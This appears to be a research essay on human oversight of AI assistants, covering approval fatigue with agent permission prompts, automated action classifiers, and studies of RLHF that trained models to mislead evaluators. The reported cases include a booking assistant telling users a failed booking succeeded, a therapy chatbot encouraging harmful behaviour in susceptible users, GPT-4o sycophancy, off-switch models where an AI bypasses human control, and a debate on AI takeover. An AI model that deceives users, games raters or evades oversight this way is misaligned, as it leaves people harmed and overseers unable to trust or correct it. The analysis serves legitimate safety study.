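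This looks far higher than the 15.8% for Claude, but the conditions were very different. PISTA stopped to let people inspect its work and suggested what to ask, and the participants knew researchers were watching. Most also reported that they normally double-check an AI's calculations by hand. Even then, six of the sixteen never used the explanation feature, and the others typically used it only once or twice.

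They were much keener to make changes. Fifteen of the sixteen used a feature for exploring alternative versions of the spreadsheet, typically three times each. PISTA creates a new version when a user edits a step that later steps depend on, so people could correct the agent and compare the results without asking it for a reason. Correcting a mistake is better for oversight than only asking about it, provided the user knows what the result should be.

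The pauses may have helped people find mistakes. One participant said PISTA's step-by-step account drew their attention to a formatting decision they would not have thought to check. On average, participants detected 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the ordinary agent, but with sixteen people, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. They completed about the same share of the subtasks with PISTA (53%) as with the ordinary agent (50%).

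Several participants trusted PISTA more because they could inspect its reasoning. One said they therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work, although nearly half of the subtasks were still incomplete or wrong.

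## Do people question a system less as it becomes more reliable?

People generally check an automated system less once it has been working well and they have come to rely on it. Researchers call this *complacency*, though checking less can be sensible when there are fewer mistakes to find.

Checking can fall, or become less effective, for at least three reasons:

- **Justified trust:** mistakes have become so rare or so cheap that careful checking is no longer worth the time.
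- **Habit:** the person has approved so many outputs that she no longer reads them, whatever their quality.
- **Rarity:** she is still looking, but people are bad at spotting things that seldom appear.

All three may affect a traveller whose assistant has booked forty flights correctly. In most studies, researchers measure how long people look at outputs, how many faults they detect or which actions they block. Researchers rarely count how often people ask for explanations, although someone who has stopped looking at an output is unlikely to ask about it.

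### Watching the gauges

The best-known experiments come from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a simple flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about what appears to be the first of the two experiments, with 24 people.

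Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while a program monitored four gauges. The program was meant to correct any pointer that drifted out of place, which happened sixteen times every ten minutes. When it missed a malfunction, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. Participants knew that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

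For one group, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half the people in that group and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in every later period the people with the changing program caught more of what it missed. They were soon catching over 80%, while the rate for people with the unchanging program stayed low. When the researchers switched the program off for the last twenty minutes, the people who had used the unchanging program improved but never caught up with the other group.

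The experiment found that performance depended on whether the program's reliability was steady, though it is often taken to show that people check a reliable machine less. Among people whose program never changed, those with the better program did no worse than those with the poor one. The groups with steady and changing programs both had an average of 4.5 missed malfunctions to find every ten minutes, so neither a better program nor rarer faults can explain the gap between them. The researchers suggest that people judge an unchanging machine early and then stop revising that judgment, which is closest to habit.

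The comparison of the better and poorer programs probably involved only about six people on each side, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Even the better program missed one malfunction in eight, far more than most people would accept from a booking assistant. The researchers thought complacency could still do damage at 99% reliability or above, but did not test that.

Complacency also disappeared when watching the gauges was the participants' only task. They then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. This limits the finding but offers little reassurance about AI assistants, since people usually hand over a job so that they can do something else. Participants who had other tasks missed failures even though the pointer was visibly in the wrong place on the screen.

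### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A more recent experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, varied the quality of an AI's advice. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from data on people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

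Dell'Acqua randomly assigned participants to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI read in their instructions how accurate it was. Participants judged twelve practice applications with feedback, then the remaining 32 without it.

Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate followed its advice less often, spent more time on each application and opened more of the candidate's details than those whose AI was 85% accurate. But they also spent longer than recruiters who had no AI, so part of the difference may be extra effort prompted by the less accurate AI rather than reduced effort with the more accurate one.

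Dell'Acqua's mathematical model explains why better advice could lead to worse decisions. In the model, a recruiter can follow the AI for free or pay a cost, in effort, to find the right answer for certain. Suppose that a right decision is worth 1 to her and checking costs 0.2. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, checking adds 0.25 to her chance of being right, so she checks and gets every decision right. With an 85% AI it adds only 0.15, so she follows the advice and gets 15% of decisions wrong. (These costs are invented, and in the full model the strength of the AI's signal varies between candidates.)

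She isn't being careless, because she is better off with the better AI even after subtracting the effort of checking, at 0.85 against 0.80, although her employer gets worse decisions with it.

Real recruiters could not find the right answer just by trying harder. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that they were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with an AI that was 75% accurate, and 74.4% with one that was 85% accurate. The last group would have been right about 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, so judged by accuracy alone, they should have trusted the AI more.

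The evidence for the one-point advantage for the worse AI is also weak. The advantage was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua combined recruiters' decisions with how confident they felt. Collins points out that the two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as in the percentage, which could have produced the effect. The better one was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Collins doubts that the result on accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

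Popular accounts have overstated the finding. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, but Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says they made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

The drop in effort is still useful evidence about justified trust. Every recruiter judged the same number of applications, so habit can't explain the difference between the groups. Recruiters also had little chance to notice that one AI made mistakes less often, because only eight practice applications included both AI advice and feedback. The remaining explanation is what the instructions had told them about the AI's quality.

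### How far should checking fall?

Someone who trusts a system exactly as much as it deserves will still let some mistakes through. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long this person should spend checking. Suppose each minute of checking halves the mistakes that remain, and she stops when 1% of outputs are still wrong, since another minute of checking wouldn't be worthwhile. If the system improves from getting 8% of outputs wrong to 2%, she goes from checking each one for three minutes to checking for one, and 1% of the outputs she accepts are still wrong.

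The system now makes a quarter as many errors, and she has used the whole improvement to save time, so the outputs she accepts are wrong as often as before. The model predicts this for users who know the true error rate, as long as errors are common enough to be worth checking for. If she wrongly believes that the 8% system has an error rate of 2%, she will check for only one minute, and 4% of the outputs she accepts will be wrong instead of 1%. An observer who saw only that she checked for one minute could not tell whether her trust was justified.

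Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI for drawing diagrams and made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. But the experiment measured whether people used the AI, and someone can keep using a system while checking everything it produces.

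A poor record doesn't always stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76. The paper reports that people who saw the AI's answers to such questions adopted the wrong ones more often than not. The experiment did not vary the AI's reliability, so it can't show that people check a more reliable system less.

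In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they deliberately checked a system's work less after it had repeatedly done well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. They also checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. Some accounts suggested that people could stop checking without realising it at the time. A failure could make them careful again, but only if they could see it.

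### Clicking "approve"

The largest published figures on checking come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to show a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

Approval rates can be high even when people read every command. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably routine but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

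Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. General trust in Claude can't easily explain this gap, because both figures concern the same product. A better explanation is that users have opinions about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a typical session, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who knows what she wants to build can see when a plan departs from it, but she may have no expectations about a particular command. She may also reject a plan because she has changed her mind, rather than because the plan is mistaken.

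Permission prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents that handle files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run, so reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help much.

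Many Claude Code users have reduced the number of permission prompts they see. Anthropic reports that 62% have ever switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

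### One dangerous command

To find out whether people would approve a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring.

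Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company's figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having a person review every command as well would therefore have stopped only six more, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%.

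Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check blocked about the same share throughout. The testers' decline looks like habit. Claude did not become safer during a session, so a real improvement can't explain it. But fifty harmless prompts also give a person some reason to believe that dangerous ones are rare. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, the people who saw the late commands would have been hastier than those who saw the early ones.

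Fatigue during the session also explains only a small part of the failure. Even early on, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. If nobody had got worse as the session went on, about 17% of testers overall would have withheld approval, instead of 13.6%. Some testers may have formed the habit in earlier work, and others may not have understood the command or cared what happened.

The testers had little reason to care, because they were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. Programmers protecting their own files might do considerably better. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

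Anthropic published the results to justify using the automated check by default, instead of asking the user, in new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

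The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but points out that the check would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. An earlier version missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. Anthropic warned at the time that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends that people review changes to such systems themselves.

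Other research on programmers suggests that approval can become routine. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found signs of habituation in approval rates during AI code review, but no matching decline in the language of the reviews. A thoughtful-sounding comment may therefore be poor evidence that the reviewer examined the change carefully.

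### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Approving each action isn't the only way to supervise an agent. A user can also let it work and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people do both of these things more as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between Claude's starting and stopping.)

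Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and intervening. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same view. This view has some merit, because users who approve nearly every prompt lose little protection by giving the prompts up, and interrupting takes a deliberate decision that clicking "approve" does not.

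But people often interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. In 32% of interruptions they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, people already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform Claude in only about 3% of turns.

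Interrupting also depends on noticing the problem in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and each instruction sets off an average of about ten actions. Checking the finished code may not be enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that some of an agent's actions have effects that never appear in the code, so a programmer could approve a working program without noticing that the agent had deleted something elsewhere.

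Anthropic offers other explanations for the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and new users approve each action by default. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so the rise may partly reflect differences between users rather than changes in individual users' behavior.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks of the company's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People could have intervened less because there was less to correct or because they had stopped looking.

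The change is probably to a different kind of oversight, in which users pay less attention to individual actions. Anthropic did not count the mistakes that users missed under either approach, so it is unknown whether this one catches as many mistakes. Anthropic also didn't count requests for explanations. The AI Fluency Index comes closer to counting those requests, but it covers chatbot conversations rather than agents.

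### When faults are rare

Even people who keep looking may miss a larger share of faults as faults become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often a target appeared among the items that people had to label. When targets were rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one version, where 10% of the items were targets, people missed more than half of the targets. No AI was doing the job for them, so trust in a machine didn't cause the misses. The drop in false alarms suggests that people become less ready to report a target when they seldom see one. They may also look less carefully.

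Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of the targets and decide by majority vote, the group will miss about 65%.

A more reliable system can let fewer faults through even if people catch a smaller share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people miss half of the faults when 10% of outputs are faulty, and 80% when only 1% are. Out of 1,000 outputs, they would miss 50 faults in the first case and eight in the second. So a drop in the share people catch doesn't prove that a more reliable system is more dangerous. The danger also depends on how much harm each missed fault does.

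Researchers could separate the three causes by changing the design of the tester experiment. If people check less because they judge it not worth the effort, raising the stakes should make them check more. Vasconcelos et al. found a similar effect, in which larger payments made people rely less on an AI that was wrong. *Counting the Bandages* suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the true error rate. Researchers could isolate habit by placing the dangerous command at a random point while keeping the stated risk the same, and isolate rarity by varying how many dangerous commands appear among the same number of prompts.

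Companies could run a version of this test on their own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests testing whether reviewers notice harmless but materially incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. Reviewers who know about the tests may also look harder, since they have a reason to expect a fault.

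## What happens when a system learns to anticipate what its user wants?

Even a user who never gets tired or careless will question only what catches her attention. As an assistant learns her preferences, fewer of its results will look wrong to her. Many will be right, but some may look right only because the assistant has learned what she likes to see.

The argument that this weakens oversight has three premises:

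- People ask for explanations mainly when a result departs from what they expected.
- Better preference prediction makes such departures rarer.
- Some faults don't show up as departures, because the output looks like what the user wanted.

If all three are true, questions about faults should decline faster than the faults do. This also assumes that visible faults disappear faster than hidden ones, which is likely if the system improves only at matching what users want, since a hidden fault already looks like what the user wanted. The system isn't necessarily getting worse, but users will question a smaller share of the faults that remain, and nobody can tell from their silence how many there are.

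### Three assistants

In an example with invented figures, three booking assistants each carry out 1,000 actions. Their users question 40% of the actions with visible faults and 2% of the rest, whether those have hidden faults or none.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible faults | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden faults | 20 | 20 | 110 |
| Questions from users | 58 | 24 | 24 |
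| Share of faults questioned | 34% | 15% | 5% |
| Faults left unquestioned | 80 | 26 | 114 |

Users ask 40 questions about Assistant A's visible faults and 18 about its other 900 actions. Assistant B is A after its developers fix 90 of the visible faults. Assistant C has as many faults as A, but 90 of the faults visible in A are hidden from users.

B is safer than A because only 26 of its faults go unquestioned, compared with 80 of A's, even though B's users question a smaller share of its faults. C is worse than A, with 114 unquestioned faults. B and C draw the same number of questions, so a company that only counts questions can't tell whether it has built B or C.

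Looking into each question would help, but slowly. For every 1,000 actions, users would ask about a hidden fault 0.4 times with B and 2.2 times with C. The company would need records of many thousands of actions to see the difference. It would also have to investigate questions from people who hadn't noticed anything wrong.

Most real improvements would fall somewhere between B and C, fixing some of the 90 faults and merely hiding others. On these figures, if more than about 61% of the 90 were hidden, more faults would go unquestioned than with A, even though users would ask fewer than half as many questions. The calculation treats all faults as equally harmful, which they aren't.

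### Training on approval

Developers often train AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the system towards outputs that the second model scores highly. A system can earn better ratings by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that raters don't notice, and developers can't tell which from the ratings alone.

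Three groups of researchers studied this in 2024. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the theory for people who see only part of what a system did. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. When the user compares the logs of two failed installations, only one of which shows an error, the user prefers the clean log, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

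Their main result follows from the fact that how good a system looks equals how good it is, plus the amount people overestimate it, minus the amount they underestimate it. RLHF pushes a system to look as good as possible. If it looks at least as good as the best possible system but is actually worse, people must either overestimate it more than the best system or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome *deceptive inflation*. The second becomes *overjustification* when the system does its job worse to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail.

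People who knew exactly how the system behaved in general would not be fooled, because they could judge it without relying on the log. The proof shows what the training rewards when people lack that knowledge, but it can't show how often real training produces that behavior.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on people. Thirty-five evaluators judged a model's answers to questions about long texts, with three minutes for each, and ten experienced student programmers judged its code, with ten minutes for each program. They saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct.

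| Task | What the training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | General preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks themselves. This is close to the change from A to C, where the number of faults stays about the same but fewer of them are visible.

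Complacency can't easily explain why the programmers made more mistakes when checking code written after training. They spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests. But the code had become harder to read, and wrong programs often passed all the tests the programmers wrote. Before training, wrong programs had typically failed the first test. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward, rather than training in general, was the cause.

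The evaluators' job was to find errors, and they earned more for correct verdicts, so ordinary users, who are mostly trying to get something done, might accept even more wrong answers. But the evaluators could not question the model, so the experiment measured what people accept, not what they ask about. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human judgment, chosen because the evaluators relied on simple tests.

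The third experiment included a booking assistant much like the traveller's. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the booking scenario, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, in one case by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

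A failed booking is normally visible, but here training made the failure hidden, so a real traveller might discover it only at the airport.

In another scenario, a chatbot acted as a therapist. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. This would be hard for user-triggered oversight to detect, because the users who received the harmful advice liked it. However, another AI model played the users, and the researchers had designed the scenarios so that good behaviour and good ratings would conflict. The experiments show that a model can learn this behaviour from ratings, but not how often it would do so in ordinary training.

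### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to agree with users or flatter them when they need something else. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

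The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts. It finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began a full rollback.

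Users' reactions in the trial had favored the faulty version, as the argument predicts for a fault that people like. After the release, though, user feedback helped expose the problem. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny share of them could have produced many complaints. The flattery was also fairly blatant, and a milder version might have lasted longer.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with faults users discover later, such as a ticket that turns out to be unchangeable, but it would not help with faults they never discover.

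### What a system does with a profile

More recent research suggests that human ratings reward flattery less than the GPT-4o episode might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgments and separated justified agreement from agreement with claims that the model should have challenged. The answer people preferred was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Most often, the two answers were equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

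There were exceptions. When a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the margin was 23.4 points among voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. In a collection designed to represent people from five countries, the margin was slightly negative. Whether human approval pushes a system towards C therefore seems to depend a good deal on who gives it and what they are judging.

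The same researchers did not train models on these judgments, and other evidence about training is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of 17 models. In that comparison, training on human preferences increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it.

In their experiment most relevant to preference prediction, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models. They gave 14 existing models 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with something, and measured how often the models agreed when they shouldn't have. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message raised unjustified agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the added length didn't cause the increase.

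All 14 models moved in the same direction, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The message was the same in both conditions and only the model's knowledge of the user changed, so this is good evidence that knowing a user better can make a model's answers worse in a way the user would probably like. The small effect on some models suggests that developers can largely avoid this problem.

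The users were invented and no real person read the answers, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes people would have noticed. Agreeing with a false claim is also only one kind of hidden fault. Another is buying the traveller an inflexible ticket, and an assistant that knows she likes direct morning flights isn't necessarily more likely to do that.

### How much agreement people want

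If people preferred ever more flattering systems, companies would have a reason to build them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of nearly 400 people one of four versions of the same model to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, that version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model with no special instructions and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version.

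Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They seem more likely to have disliked being contradicted than to have reacted to its accuracy, because contested policy questions have no agreed answers. But a company that chose among the four by satisfaction alone would reject the one least likely to say something false under pressure.

However, the sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary model. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people can even dislike extra flattery. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI, a more sycophantic one or none before deciding. They rated the more sycophantic AI as less useful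 and less enjoyable.

The ordinary AI was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and people's accuracy improved slightly on questions with a right answer. Most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Even with the more sycophantic AI, their choices were no further apart than with no AI. The two economists think that people allow for the flattery they have come to expect and still learn something from the advice.

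*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) seems to support the opposite view. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

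These results are consistent with each other if people like some agreement but don't want much more than current systems give them. Developers would then have little commercial reason to make systems either more or less flattering. This doesn't rule out C, because users can learn to recognise flattery and allow for it, but they can't do the same for a wrong fare or a faulty line of code that they have no way of spotting.

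### When a machine gains from asking

An assistant can also start a check itself by asking its user before it acts. Whether it has a reason to ask depends on how sure it is of what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot and a human.

The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth *u* to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about *u*.

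Without asking, the robot can get the average value of the action, E[*u*], or 0 if that average is negative. If it waits, a human who knows what is good for her allows the action only when *u* is above 0, so the average result is E[max(*u*, 0)]. The robot's gain from deferring to her is the difference:

E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0)

Suppose that a good booking is worth 10 to the traveller and a bad one costs her 20. (These values are invented too.)

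| Chance that the booking is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gain shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain but never becomes negative, so a robot facing a perfectly rational human loses nothing by leaving the switch alone. But the model leaves out the time and attention that answering takes. If we subtract 1 from the gain for each question the traveller has to answer, the assistant should ask when it is 80% sure but not when it is 99% sure. A considerate assistant ought to behave this way if its confidence is justified.

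People also make mistakes. If the traveller wrongly cancelled 5% of good bookings, asking first at 99% certainty would be worth about 9.4 to her, less than the 9.7 from acting at once. At 80% certainty, asking would still be much better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of *u* has a reason to prefer bypassing the human unless she is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

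*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) concludes that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that works out what they really want can do better for them than one that follows their instructions literally. This advantage depends on a good model of the person, and the robot does worse when it misjudges what she cares about or how rational she is. The paper suggests that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

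The traveller's original problem shows why confidence about preferences isn't enough. Her assistant knew exactly what she liked, but didn't know that she had cancelled her dentist's appointment. An assistant that treats certainty about her tastes as certainty about *u* will stop asking too soon. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a robot could know a person's preferences perfectly and still do something disastrous because it doesn't know a fact that the person does.

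In the model, the human can tell whether an action is good, so hidden faults cause a different problem. If the traveller can't tell, and approves every booking that looks right, the assistant gains nothing by asking first, even though it has good reason to be unsure. At 80% certainty, asking and acting at once are both worth 4. To make asking worthwhile, the assistant would have to tell her what she can't see, such as that the ticket can't be changed.

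*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI may avoid being switched off even if the human is rational and both want the same outcome. Giving either of them more information can make the AI either more or less deferential. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights the original paper's caveat that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to bypass the human and learn from that source. A long record of a user's past choices could be such a source.

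A machine may not need to be unsure of what people want in order to accept correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that meets formal criteria for accepting shutdown and correction without this uncertainty. All of these models describe ideally rational agents. Current assistants ask for permission largely because their developers designed or trained them to, so the models are better evidence of what would be reasonable than of what existing products do.

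### Questions nobody thinks to ask

Training on approval can hide faults, but questioning may also miss faults that nothing hides. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people overseeing a system more intelligent than they are won't know which questions to ask. If they never ask about effects they wouldn't notice, the system has no reason to think about deceiving them and simply goes ahead, so someone searching its reasoning for deception would find none.

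In the traveller's case, if nobody ever asks about ticket conditions, the assistant doesn't have to conceal anything when it buys an unchangeable ticket and never mentions the conditions.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments, which were discussing AI systems that seize power. People would presumably be trying hard to notice this. If they failed, Shlegeris thought the most obvious explanation would be that the AI was working to stop them from noticing, which requires it to think about what they will notice. He accepted that a powerful enough AI could take over without considering human resistance, much as people build houses without considering the ants on the land, but he thought this was substantially less likely.

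Shlegeris also suggested asking the AI directly whether people would be happy with the results of the action it proposed, every five minutes if necessary. He expected many misaligned systems to be able to answer such questions correctly before they became powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

Wentworth gave three reasons for doubt. Large organisations might never ask the question. Nobody knew how to train an AI to answer it from its own knowledge of the world, instead of producing plausible text. And people could be happy with an outcome only because they hadn't noticed part of it. Ramana Kumar, another commenter, rejected the first reason and expected people to ask. Wentworth thought his disagreement with Shlegeris depended on how much more capable than people AI systems will be, and that even a modest advantage would be enough.

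Wen and colleagues' later results give Wentworth some support. They tested a detection method that had almost perfectly identified models that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own model, whose misleading answers came from ordinary training, the method did little better than guessing. This shows that wrong answers can become more convincing without leaving the signs of deception that researchers know how to look for. The model may still have reasoned deceptively in a way the method was unsuited to detect.

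Shlegeris's proposal answers part of the original argument well, because an overseer who questions the system every five minutes doesn't need a surprise to prompt the question. It suits an AI company better than a traveller, who is unlikely to question her assistant that often about a flight that looks fine.

### How well the premises hold up

People also ask questions for reasons other than surprise, such as wanting to learn something. The 2% in the example allows for this, but it could be too low. If users questioned 10% of everything other than visible faults, they would ask roughly 103 questions with either B or C. They would question 20% of B's faults and 12.5% of C's. That is a real improvement for C, but 105 of its faults would still go unquestioned, and the two assistants would still be indistinguishable by the number of questions users ask.

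Good surprises can also prompt questions, as the fictitious dating site suggested. Most of these questions would be about outputs with nothing wrong. But a surprisingly cheap fare often comes with restrictive conditions, so a traveller who asks why it is so cheap might learn that she can't change the ticket. When a hidden fault comes with an obvious benefit, users may therefore ask more questions than the example assumes.

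People may ask fewer questions when a result matches their expectations. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes earlier research in which AI advice made people more certain when it agreed with their first judgment. People who are more certain presumably have less reason to ask questions, although that research didn't count how many they asked.

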